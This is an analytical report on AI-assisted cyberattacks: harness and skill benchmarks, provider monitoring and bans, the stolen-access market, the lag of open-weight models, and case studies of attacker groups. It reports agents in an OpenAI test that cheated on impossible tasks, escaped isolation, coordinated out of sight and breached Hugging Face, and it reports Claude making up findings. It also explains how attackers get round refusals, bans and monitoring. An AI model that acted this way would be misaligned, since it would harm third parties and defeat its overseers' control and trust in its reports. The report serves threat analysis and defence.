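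The availability of feedback explains the results somewhat better than model strength does. Bespoke harnesses added fairly little on the web challenges, where agents could look for a flag, and did worse in Xu and colleagues' study, where agents could run tests. ExploreRepair and ChainAgent had no ready-made check of this kind, and they had the largest leads. A designed procedure may partly make up for the missing feedback. This explanation is also incomplete, since the bespoke systems' leads were small with Luna and Qwen.

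To test the hypothesis about weaker models, researchers would need to run one purpose-built harness and at least two general-purpose ones with a series of models from the same family. The tasks would need to be unpublished and hard enough that no combination of harness and model solved nearly all of them. If the hypothesis is right, the purpose-built harness should eliminate a steadily smaller share of the general-purpose harnesses' failures as the models improve.

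If results varied as much as Codex's did, such a test would need about 12 passes through 104 challenges with each combination of harness and model to reliably distinguish a residual of 10 points from one of 5. Testing two harnesses with two models would cost only about $2,000 at the prices Dhakal and colleagues report.

### Skill files

An expert can also improve a general-purpose agent by writing a *skill*, a set of instructions (sometimes with scripts) that the agent loads for a particular kind of work. Anyone can then copy the skill. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, collected 12,402 distinct security skills from three public marketplaces and judged that 7,476 of them dealt with detecting flaws.

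The researchers tested 37 of these skills in Claude Code with four models on 100 recent flaws in the Linux kernel. They told the agent which files to examine, but only 11.1% of the 14,800 runs identified the right function, the faulty statement and the type of flaw. Success rates ranged from 3% to 15.75% depending on the skill, and from 5.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Copying a skill therefore doesn't guarantee expert results. Every run used a skill, so the study didn't measure how much skills help. They could even make results worse, as the security instructions did in Dhakal and colleagues' tests.

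An AI model can do some of the work of improving skills. Xue and colleagues had a model revise five of the best skills after studying their failed runs. The average success rate on 100 new flaws rose from 6.05% to 11.20%, which is still low. No human expert had to work out the improvements, but the process required 100 other flaws with known answers.

According to Anthropic, the Russian espionage group already used Claude Code skills to control its automated workflows. Those skills contained the group's own expertise, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could achieve with a copy of them.

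### Bespoke harnesses that anyone can download

People who can't design a custom harness may be able to download one. Anthropic documented the method used in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in 2025, and says that public frameworks for offensive agents "reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them". In one of its cases, a criminal ran an open-source security-testing platform against web applications, and the platform's agents worked without supervision. But the criminal was already an experienced attacker who had broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms.

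The architecture residual is a rough estimate of how much such a download would help someone who already has a general-purpose agent. If a public framework performed as well as MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 did on the web challenges, it would add about 5 to 10 percentage points to the success rate of a single attempt. Running Codex twice would give a similar improvement. In that case, publishing a framework would matter less than the general availability of agents like Codex.

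A framework might help someone more if they use an open-weight model to avoid a provider's monitoring, since the best of these models trail the frontier by several months. ExploreRepair and ChainAgent both outperformed Codex by a wide margin with DeepSeek's models. But neither study measured complete attacks, and a plain agent closed about half of the gap between Codex and ExploreRepair.

Atlantis fell behind general-purpose agents about a year after it won its contest. Anyone who downloads a framework like this has to replace parts that no longer suit newer models. The makers of general-purpose agents do this maintenance for all their users, including people who couldn't do it themselves. Public frameworks may therefore help competent attackers, who can repair and adapt them, more than they help novices.

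## Dependence on AI providers: monitoring, account bans and stolen access

Even a free, well-maintained attack framework does nothing without a model. The most capable models run on their makers' computers, and customers send requests to them over the internet. If the AI provider closed the account behind the accountant's invoice system, the code would keep collecting attachments from the mailbox, but no model would read them. A criminal's pipeline would fail in the same way, however skilled or well funded its builder was.

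An account ban stops only pipelines that call the provider's model as they run. Software that a coding assistant has finished writing will keep running after a ban, although its owner may struggle to repair it. How well bans work also depends on how quickly providers notice misuse and how easily banned users can regain access to a capable model.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

Providers start with individual requests, training their models to refuse some and running *classifiers*, programs that score requests or replies for signs of prohibited use. Google protects Gemini with both classifiers and safeguards inside the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for things like ransomware as they arrive.

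When few requests are malicious, an alarm from a classifier is weak evidence that a request is malicious. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones out of a million. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Investigators therefore look at the account as a whole. They can read weeks of requests together and compare them with what they know about existing criminal groups. Some investigations start outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation. If investigators conclude that an account has broken the rules, the provider bans it, along with any others it can link to the same people.

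Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities, other companies and sometimes victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says Google works with law enforcement where appropriate and uses lessons from past cases to improve its classifiers and models.

Sharing information about banned users matters because they may already have accounts with other AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the people the company banned appeared to be using several AI models. The company's 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different points in their work. One company's ban would then disable only part of a pipeline, unless the other companies acted too.

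Providers check users' identities for some sensitive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using its models for tasks that could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic has also studied its most capable model's hacking abilities before offering it to the wider public. It reports no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and says that a criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to access a pre-release Claude model failed every time. These reports are encouraging, but they cover only the misuse Anthropic has detected.

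### How long access lasts and how quickly it returns

A simple model shows how much a ban costs an attacker. If access lasts for an average time L, and replacing it takes an average time R, then

share of time the pipeline runs = L/(L + R)

Suppose a provider has a 20% chance of banning the attacker each week. Access lasts five weeks on average (1/0.2). The pipeline runs about 97% of the time if the attacker can replace lost access in a day, and about 71% if replacement takes two weeks. The table gives the results for other values.

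| Chance of a ban each week | Average life of access | Replacement in 1 day | Replacement in 2 weeks | Replacement in 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 weeks | 99% | 91% | 61% |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 97% | 71% | 28% |
| 50% | 2 weeks | 93% | 50% | 13% |

Better detection achieves little against someone who can replace lost access in a day. Raising the weekly chance of a ban from 20% to 50% reduces the share of time that person can operate by only four percentage points. If the chance of a ban stays at 20% but replacing access takes two weeks instead of a day, that share falls by 26 points.

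Identity checks can help even if they don't make misuse any easier to spot, because they can make a banned account slower to replace. Opening another ordinary account may take minutes, while establishing a second professional identity that would pass a check could take months.

Google says that some attackers try to replace lost access faster by pooling accounts from several providers or automating the creation of new ones. It also describes a malicious Android program that relies on Gemini to decide what to do on a victim's phone. Google disabled the assets linked to the program, but its designers had already built it so that its access to Gemini could be replaced remotely.

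Spare accounts help most when the provider doesn't know they belong to the same attacker. Suppose an attacker has two accounts, each with the 20% weekly risk of a ban and a two-week replacement time. If the bans are independent, at least one account works about 92% of the time. If investigators always link the two and ban them together, the figure falls to 71%, the same as for a single account. Investigating for longer before banning the first account can therefore be worthwhile, although the attack may continue in the meantime.

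This model of ban risk is less useful for attacks that finish quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. If a 20% weekly risk were spread evenly over the week, the chance of a ban within six hours would be 0.8%. Over the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to complete AISI's Zero Energy exercise, it would be 2%.

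The risk of an account ban wouldn't be constant, because a burst of obvious hacking is more likely to attract attention than a quiet week. But an investigation that takes days is too slow to stop a six-hour attack. Blocking the requests themselves is more useful against an attack that short, provided a classifier recognises them.

### How Anthropic found and chose 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

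Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those that Anthropic investigated and banned in that period, keeping the ones with enough detail to classify. Someone who asked two suspicious questions and left would probably not have qualified, so the sample is likely to overrepresent persistent users. They also treat each account as one actor, although one person can have several accounts.

The largest gap in the data is the malicious users Anthropic never caught. A provider could publish a study of 832 accounts whether it had detected nearly all of its malicious users or only 1% of them. Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores they found during the year.

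Evidence gathered independently of providers could help measure how much misuse they miss. The files in Cisco Talos's study came from the users' side, so they could include misuse that no provider had noticed. If researchers recovered logs from 100 malicious accounts and learned that providers had already banned 60, the estimated detection rate would be about 60%. That rate would apply only to people careless enough to expose their logs, who may also be easier for providers to catch.

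The study is more informative about what a ban interrupts. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. A ban would immediately disrupt an attack in which Claude was choosing the next step, but it might come too late to stop someone from using a program Claude had already finished.

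Builders who constantly need AI to make repairs depend on their provider for longer. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software after each detection. If it had lost access to the model, it would no longer have been able to do this unless it had another suitable one.

### What refusals and bans have stopped

Talos concludes that refusals provided little protection. Most of the people it studied got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques, and the problem wasn't limited to one model or company. When one model kept refusing, one person switched to another without such restrictions, which completed the work.

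Models did not always comply. When some apparent novices asked for tests of companies' systems, models often demanded proof of permission. One model agreed to run checks that only read information but refused to change anything on the target. Anthropic also reports that Claude refused to help the operation in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, which could have put them in danger. The operator then used claims from anonymous sources instead.

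Talos may have missed people who gave up after the first refusal, but its cases show that a determined user can often get past refusals. In RAND's trial, many participants who met a refusal also got an answer eventually. Refusals seem to work better at delaying users and giving investigators a signal than at stopping misuse on their own.

Bans have a better chance of stopping a whole operation, and providers can sometimes act before the public sees any of it. Anthropic can detect an influence campaign while its operators are still planning and writing, whereas a social media company usually sees it only after publication. One commercial network that Anthropic removed had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted little visible interest.

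It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to that failure. Anthropic notes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, so this one might have failed anyway. A fair estimate would require comparing operations that lost access early with similar ones that kept it.

OpenAI's cases also come largely from outside conventional hacking. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several scams and covert influence operations. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), the banned accounts belonged to people running romance scams, fake legal services and a state-linked harassment effort. A ban doesn't always end an operation. OpenAI's 2025 report described a probably Russian operation that returned after the company had disrupted it.

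No provider can monitor a competitor's customers. In May 2026, Google described an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes criminals developed the exploit with AI, but not with Gemini, so monitoring Gemini accounts would not have revealed it. Google found it through its other security work and helped the software's maker deal with the flaw. This may have prevented a planned mass attack.

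### The market in stolen access

An attacker who steals someone else's access doesn't need their own account. Companies that build AI into their products use *keys*, strings of characters by which the provider identifies each company and bills it for its requests. Anyone who obtains a key can run a model at the key owner's expense, and the activity initially appears to be the owner's. The thief can also sell the key.

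Anthropic reports that one political hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

These two cases don't show how long stolen access usually lasts, especially since Anthropic selected its most notable cases for publication. Three weeks of access wouldn't be unusual even with fairly good detection. If attackers had a 20% chance of losing each key in any given week, about half of the keys would still work after three weeks.

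Anthropic describes a supply chain behind such attacks, in which some groups steal keys and login sessions, brokers sell them on, and fraudulent resellers use them to offer cheap access to AI models. When one key runs out, the reseller moves customers to another. In terms of the availability model, the reseller, rather than the customer, now replaces lost access, so the customer may hardly notice a ban.

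Stolen access can be cheap. The identity-management company Okta found a service that charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude models. At those rates, a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated company networks would cost roughly $4 to $13 instead of $85.

Buyers of resold access may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic found one reseller that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The reseller's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details. A criminal who thought their pipeline was running on a leading model might blame the pipeline for failures that a weaker model had caused.

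Stolen sessions also expire. Okta counted 561 Anthropic login tokens in one collection of stolen data, and 164 (29%) had not expired when the collection appeared online. An account's owner may also notice strange activity and shut the thief out before the session expires. Gizmodo reports that some sellers offer 24-hour support and money-back guarantees, which suggests that they expect access to fail and usually have more to sell.

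Demand for stolen AI access seems to be growing. In September 2026, Google reported that the average price of stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Enforcement could have raised prices by making accounts scarcer, but Google also saw a sharp rise in demand. It described one intruder who ran AI models through a victim's cloud account, which avoids the need to buy an AI account.

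Kasada, a company that sells protection against automated abuse, says sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. This 640-fold rise is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because it could reflect one large new seller or a change in how Kasada counts sales.

Many buyers are probably not attackers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says it is highly probable that users in China are getting around regional restrictions on American models. Someone who buys a stolen account to write school essays adds to the sales figures but doesn't threaten anyone's network. Such customers still help attackers indirectly, because they make it profitable for sellers to keep a large stock of working accounts.

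The provider can't fix this problem alone, because customers who accidentally publish their keys give thieves new access as fast as the provider can remove the old. Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems. If customers did so, thieves would take longer to replace lost access. Based on the availability model, that delay would probably help more than a modest improvement in detection.

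### Open-weight models turn the barrier into a delay

Bans don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. AISI says that once a model's parameters are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusals offer little protection because users can often remove them.

Some models rarely refuse potentially harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either harmful or legitimate ends.

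The main protection left is that open-weight models are less capable than closed models, whose parameters are private. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It measured the gap by finding the closed model that performed about as well and comparing the release dates. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

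| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate hacking tasks | Matched models released 4 months earlier | Matched a model released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones (32-step attack) | Matched a model released almost 7 months earlier | Did worse than a model released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last result suggests that DeepSeek's model lagged by more than this on long attacks. AISI used fewer long attacks than separate tasks, so it has less evidence about them. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

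Because of this lag, dependence on a provider only delays any particular attack. If a hosted model first becomes able to carry out an attack in January and the lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same between May and August. From then on, no ban can keep the attack out of reach of anyone with the computing power to run the open-weight model.

The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. A software company that uses the hosted model in January to find and fix the relevant flaws may be safe by May, but a hospital that installs updates once a year may gain nothing.

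The delay could also be longer for the newest abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both arrived in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match them between August and November, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### What an attacker gives up by switching

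An attacker who moves to an open-weight model loses some ability, particularly on long attacks. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on average for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The loss may not matter to someone who needs the model for only a small part of an attack, such as sorting through possible flaws in source code.

An attacker doesn't necessarily pay more to use a model other than Opus. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved reliably, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50.

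But these are the prices the models' makers charge to host them, and a customer who pays them still depends on a provider that could close the account. Full independence requires owning suitable computers and having someone who can keep the model running on them. Renting the computers is easier, but the rental company can also end the service, even if it can't easily see what the model is doing.

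This may be why many criminals still use the large providers. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's findings, says that most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services. It gives the example of Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for crime but which ran on commercial and open-source tools. Its users may have been more exposed to bans than they realised.

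The choice between hosted and open-weight models also depends on how well bans work. If bans leave a hosted pipeline running 71% of the time, an open-weight pipeline that makes the same number of attempts per hour while running would achieve more as long as its success rate per attempt was above 71% of the hosted one's. If the attacker could replace hosted access in a day, that threshold would rise to 97%. On a task that only a hosted model can do, the attacker has no reason to switch, however frequent the bans are.

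Stricter enforcement would push attackers towards open-weight models, starting with the tasks those models already do nearly as well as providers' hosted models. This shift would be hard to see because providers can count only the people who use their services. A fall in account bans could mean that fewer people were attempting attacks, or that more attackers had moved to models that nobody monitors.

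## Who has built such pipelines, and with what skill and resources

Most public accounts of attacks in which AI did much of the work come from AI providers, which can study the attackers among their own customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such attack, and the company's September 2026 report describes several more. Anthropic gives each group of attackers a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

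Evidence from anyone else is rarer. Microsoft (2026) tracked part of one group's activity. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best documented case, because Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI published a technical report, and outside researchers examined the agents' records. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

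| Operation | People | Prior skill | Origin of the tools | What AI did | What people did | Outcome | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown number | State-backed group | Own framework around open-source tools | 80–90% of tactical work | Built the framework, chose targets, approved key steps | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Anthropic |
| GTG-20006 | More than one | Experienced Russian spies | Own toolkit and workflows | Helped at every stage, rebuilt detected software | Chose targets, refined workflows | Over 20 targets, mail from at least 8 | Anthropic; Microsoft in part |
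| GTG-10007 | Several, including two undergraduates | Computing students, one a former security intern | Own workflows | Searched for flaws, wrote exploits, scouted networks | Built the system, took part in break-ins | About 50 targets, at least 3 breached | Anthropic |
| GTG-50014 | Several | Suspected members of an extortion network | Own tools | Nearly all the work in one theft | Set goals, extorted victims | Data from about 200 organisations in one theft | Anthropic |
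| GTG-50029 | One | Unknown | Public agent framework and custom tools | Scouted targets, helped write exploits and software | Chose targets, published stolen data | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face breach | Nobody planned it | Not applicable | OpenAI's models and test system | The whole attack | Set up the test | Administrator access to some systems | OpenAI, METR, the victim |

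### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its reasons include overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and the attackers' working hours. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus".

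The group built its own framework, in which several copies of Claude worked on different parts of an attack while other software kept track of the results. The tools inside it were overwhelmingly open-source programs that professional security testers use, and the group put its effort into connecting them to the model. Anthropic thinks such attacks could spread quickly because so little of the system was proprietary.

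Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in. In two examples from Anthropic, Claude worked for a total of 3 to 10 hours while the operator worked for 7 to 30 minutes.

The estimate seems to cover only the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building the framework was the hardest part and took intensive human work. If people spent 1,000 hours building it, and the attacks took 50 hours for each of 30 targets, with people doing 15% of the attack work, then people did about half of all the work. Another group that got a copy of the framework would have to do only that 15%, plus the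 work of installing and maintaining the copy.

Claude also claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to find, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein still estimates that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

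### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside researchers questioned the report within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could look for in their own systems. He also said that defenders could already detect the techniques involved. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that organisations had no way to tell whether they were victims too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners.

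Klein's reply answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders without help, at least for those partners, but it doesn't let anyone else verify the account. Anthropic also didn't name the victims. A day after publication, the company corrected its public summary of the attack's peak from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Anthropic does benefit when people believe its models are powerful. But it also admitted that spies had used its product for a time without being caught and that the product had made things up, which are odd things to put in an advertisement.

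Other critics doubted that AI could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But Anthropic's 90% is the share of the work done by AI, not its success rate, and the attackers got hallucinations too. Later tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy exercise, also make the claim more plausible.

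It is harder to say whether AI made the group more effective. Ars Technica asks how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using conventional methods would have done better. Murray suspects that Claude's false reports may explain the low success rate. The targets may also have been hard to break into. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders don't know which tasks AI sped up and which standard tools could have done as well. Without that comparison, nobody can estimate the uplift. If Klein is right about the labour saved, though, a few successes could still have justified the time the group spent.

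Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker could monitor the group's activity. She would have expected the group to build something in-house, and suggested that it may have wanted publicity. If so, the campaign is weak evidence of how state groups normally use AI, since groups using their own models would not appear in Anthropic's reports.

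### Professional spies with automated tools

There is more outside support for Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI helped at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

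On 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described attacks on hotel networks that it had observed since early May. It attributed them to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. According to CyberInsider, Midnight Blizzard has long spied on governments, diplomats and technology providers, and Microsoft had seen AI-assisted operations as early as February. Anthropic says the hotel attacks were part of the operation it found among its own users.

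Microsoft and Anthropic, which could see different parts of the operation, therefore agree on who was probably behind it and that AI was involved. Their conclusions may not be fully independent, because Anthropic knew of Microsoft's report and such companies often share intelligence privately. Microsoft's evidence also mainly concerns the hotel attacks, so most of the figures for stolen data depend on Anthropic alone.

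GTG-20006 and GTG-1002 were both sophisticated groups already, so neither can support Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". They are much better evidence that AI saves experts time.

### Students and established criminals

GTG-10007 looks like a better test of the claim. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes it as two Chinese undergraduates running an automated system for finding software flaws, but Anthropic itself refers to several Chinese-speaking operators and identifies two of them as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the group or the backgrounds of the other members.

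The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Thirteen agents collected documents from public websites on a schedule, while others searched for flaws in network equipment and security software. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic doesn't say that the manufacturers confirmed them, so some may not be real. The group validated several new flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

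A few junior people would once have struggled to keep so many projects going. The case therefore supports a weaker version of Anthropic's claim, that AI lets people with some training do work that used to require a larger and more senior team. In the Talos cases, too, the people who gained most already knew something about their work. The members of GTG-10007 also built the workflows and took part in break-ins themselves rather than leaving everything to the model.

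GTG-50014 consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. After breaching a software provider, one affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same operation copied login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

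Anthropic says that operators like these often may not understand the systems they attack. They give the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data, and let it work out how. This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace technical knowledge of a particular target. But the operators still knew where to get stolen access, which data was valuable and how to pressure a victim. Some also had obvious gaps in their skills; one ran a large system for collecting stolen credentials but left parts of it exposed online.

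### The lone hacktivist

The person behind GTG-50029 comes closest to the kind of attacker Anthropic's claim describes. In the spring of 2026, this French speaker attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen material included records of party donors and members. The attacker combined it with data from earlier breaches in a search service with tens of millions of rows, which let people search by name for individuals linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person built the entire service.

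The hacktivist needed few resources. The campaign ran on stolen keys, and Anthropic says the attacker used a public framework for offensive agents. The premise that skill and money are barriers should fail here, because other people had already covered much of the cost of building and running the pipeline.

Anthropic doesn't report the hacktivist's education, job or previous attacks. It presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, yet this person also built custom tools and used a previously unknown flaw in website software. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. A capable programmer could have directed this work, and perhaps a persistent beginner could have too. The attacker's heavy reliance on AI doesn't prove they were a beginner, since experts also rely on it.

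The hacktivist got into a third of their targets, while the Chinese group got into only a handful of about 30. The hacktivist wasn't necessarily more skilled, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to breach than large technology companies.

### Saving labour and replacing skill

The September report offers good evidence that AI saves labour for skilled people. Single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and some breaches took only two or three hours. There is much less evidence that AI replaces skill. Of the five actors in the table who used Claude, two were state espionage groups, one belonged to an established criminal network, one was a group that included students with relevant training, and one was a person of unknown background.

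The attacks were also less sophisticated than the claim suggests. Anthropic says that none of them depended on an entirely new technique, and that most of what changed was the cost of labour. Much of their sophistication therefore lay in their scale and speed. Anthropic also says that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step instead of leaving everything to AI.

The September report includes no obvious beginner, which is modest evidence that beginners running campaigns on this scale were still rare among the attackers Anthropic caught. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so it would have had good reason to include a clear beginner if it had found one. It had already publicised the British ransomware seller, but that person sold software and wasn't known to have run attacks. Some beginners may have gone undetected, and the hacktivist may have been a beginner.

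There is little outside confirmation for any of these groups except GTG-20006. The press accounts of the students and the hacktivist repeat Anthropic's findings. Google has described other criminals using AI agents to steal credentials on a large scale, which supports the general pattern but not the details of these cases. American security agencies issued a joint warning in the same week as Anthropic's report, but it was about Chinese companies copying American models. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the new cases, so defenders can check their systems for traces of those attackers.

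In two cases outside hacking, the builders used AI in place of a team of programmers but still depended on access or equipment that software couldn't give them. The Next Web reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude as an engineering workforce to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant worked with the country's intelligence service, which could help with access to the phone networks, something Claude couldn't supply. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

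### An attack that nobody designed

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, began with a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and many of those agents looked for a way to cheat.

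METR reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

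Nobody had given the agents a plan for the attack, divided up the work or chosen the target. This is strong evidence against the premise that dangerous results come only from pipelines people designed. It is stronger evidence than the Zero Energy results, where AISI had chosen the target.

OpenAI supplied nearly everything else. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and only a few of its staff used it. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. During part of the prototype's training, agents were already using an earlier, unintended message board. Neither OpenAI nor METR gives the computing cost, but it was probably large. METR's investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free.

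The agents also had more time than an outside attacker could count on. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about earlier agent activity on 27 June and decided that the test didn't need to stop. They didn't find evidence linking their agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the breach ended. The test also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

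An outsider might not need resources on this scale. Agents running the prototype carried out the main chain of break-ins, and many of the 700 agents may have contributed little. A criminal would also name the target at the start, while OpenAI's agents spent days on other ways to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with safeguards, played a smaller part. One agent running it without those safeguards repeated a break-in method another agent had found. This suggests a commercially available model could follow a shared method even if it couldn't have led the attack.

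The basic facts of the breach are well established. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the two companies later matched the stolen credentials. The evidence about how the agents reasoned and cooperated is less complete. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says that, except where the report notes it, nothing important to the conclusions was removed.

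OpenAI warns that attackers may start using groups of agents like these deliberately. Attackers using OpenAI's own models would have to get past its safeguards and monitoring. They may soon be able to avoid this by using open-weight models comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would still have to pay for the computing. An open-weight model trained for persistence and teamwork, as OpenAI's prototype was, might take longer to appear.

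## How lower barriers change the number of capable malicious actors

Published cases describe what some attackers have done with AI, but not how many other people could do the same. Attackers hide, so they are hard to count directly. A simple model can at least show how the number of capable attackers depends on the skill an attack requires, and when lowering that requirement would make little difference.

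### A rough model

The number of people capable of a particular kind of attack is

N × s × f

where N is the number of people who want to carry it out, s is the share of them with enough skill, and f is the share of those skilled people who can get past the remaining obstacles. They need money, a way to hide from the police, a way to profit from a break-in and the nerve to risk prison.

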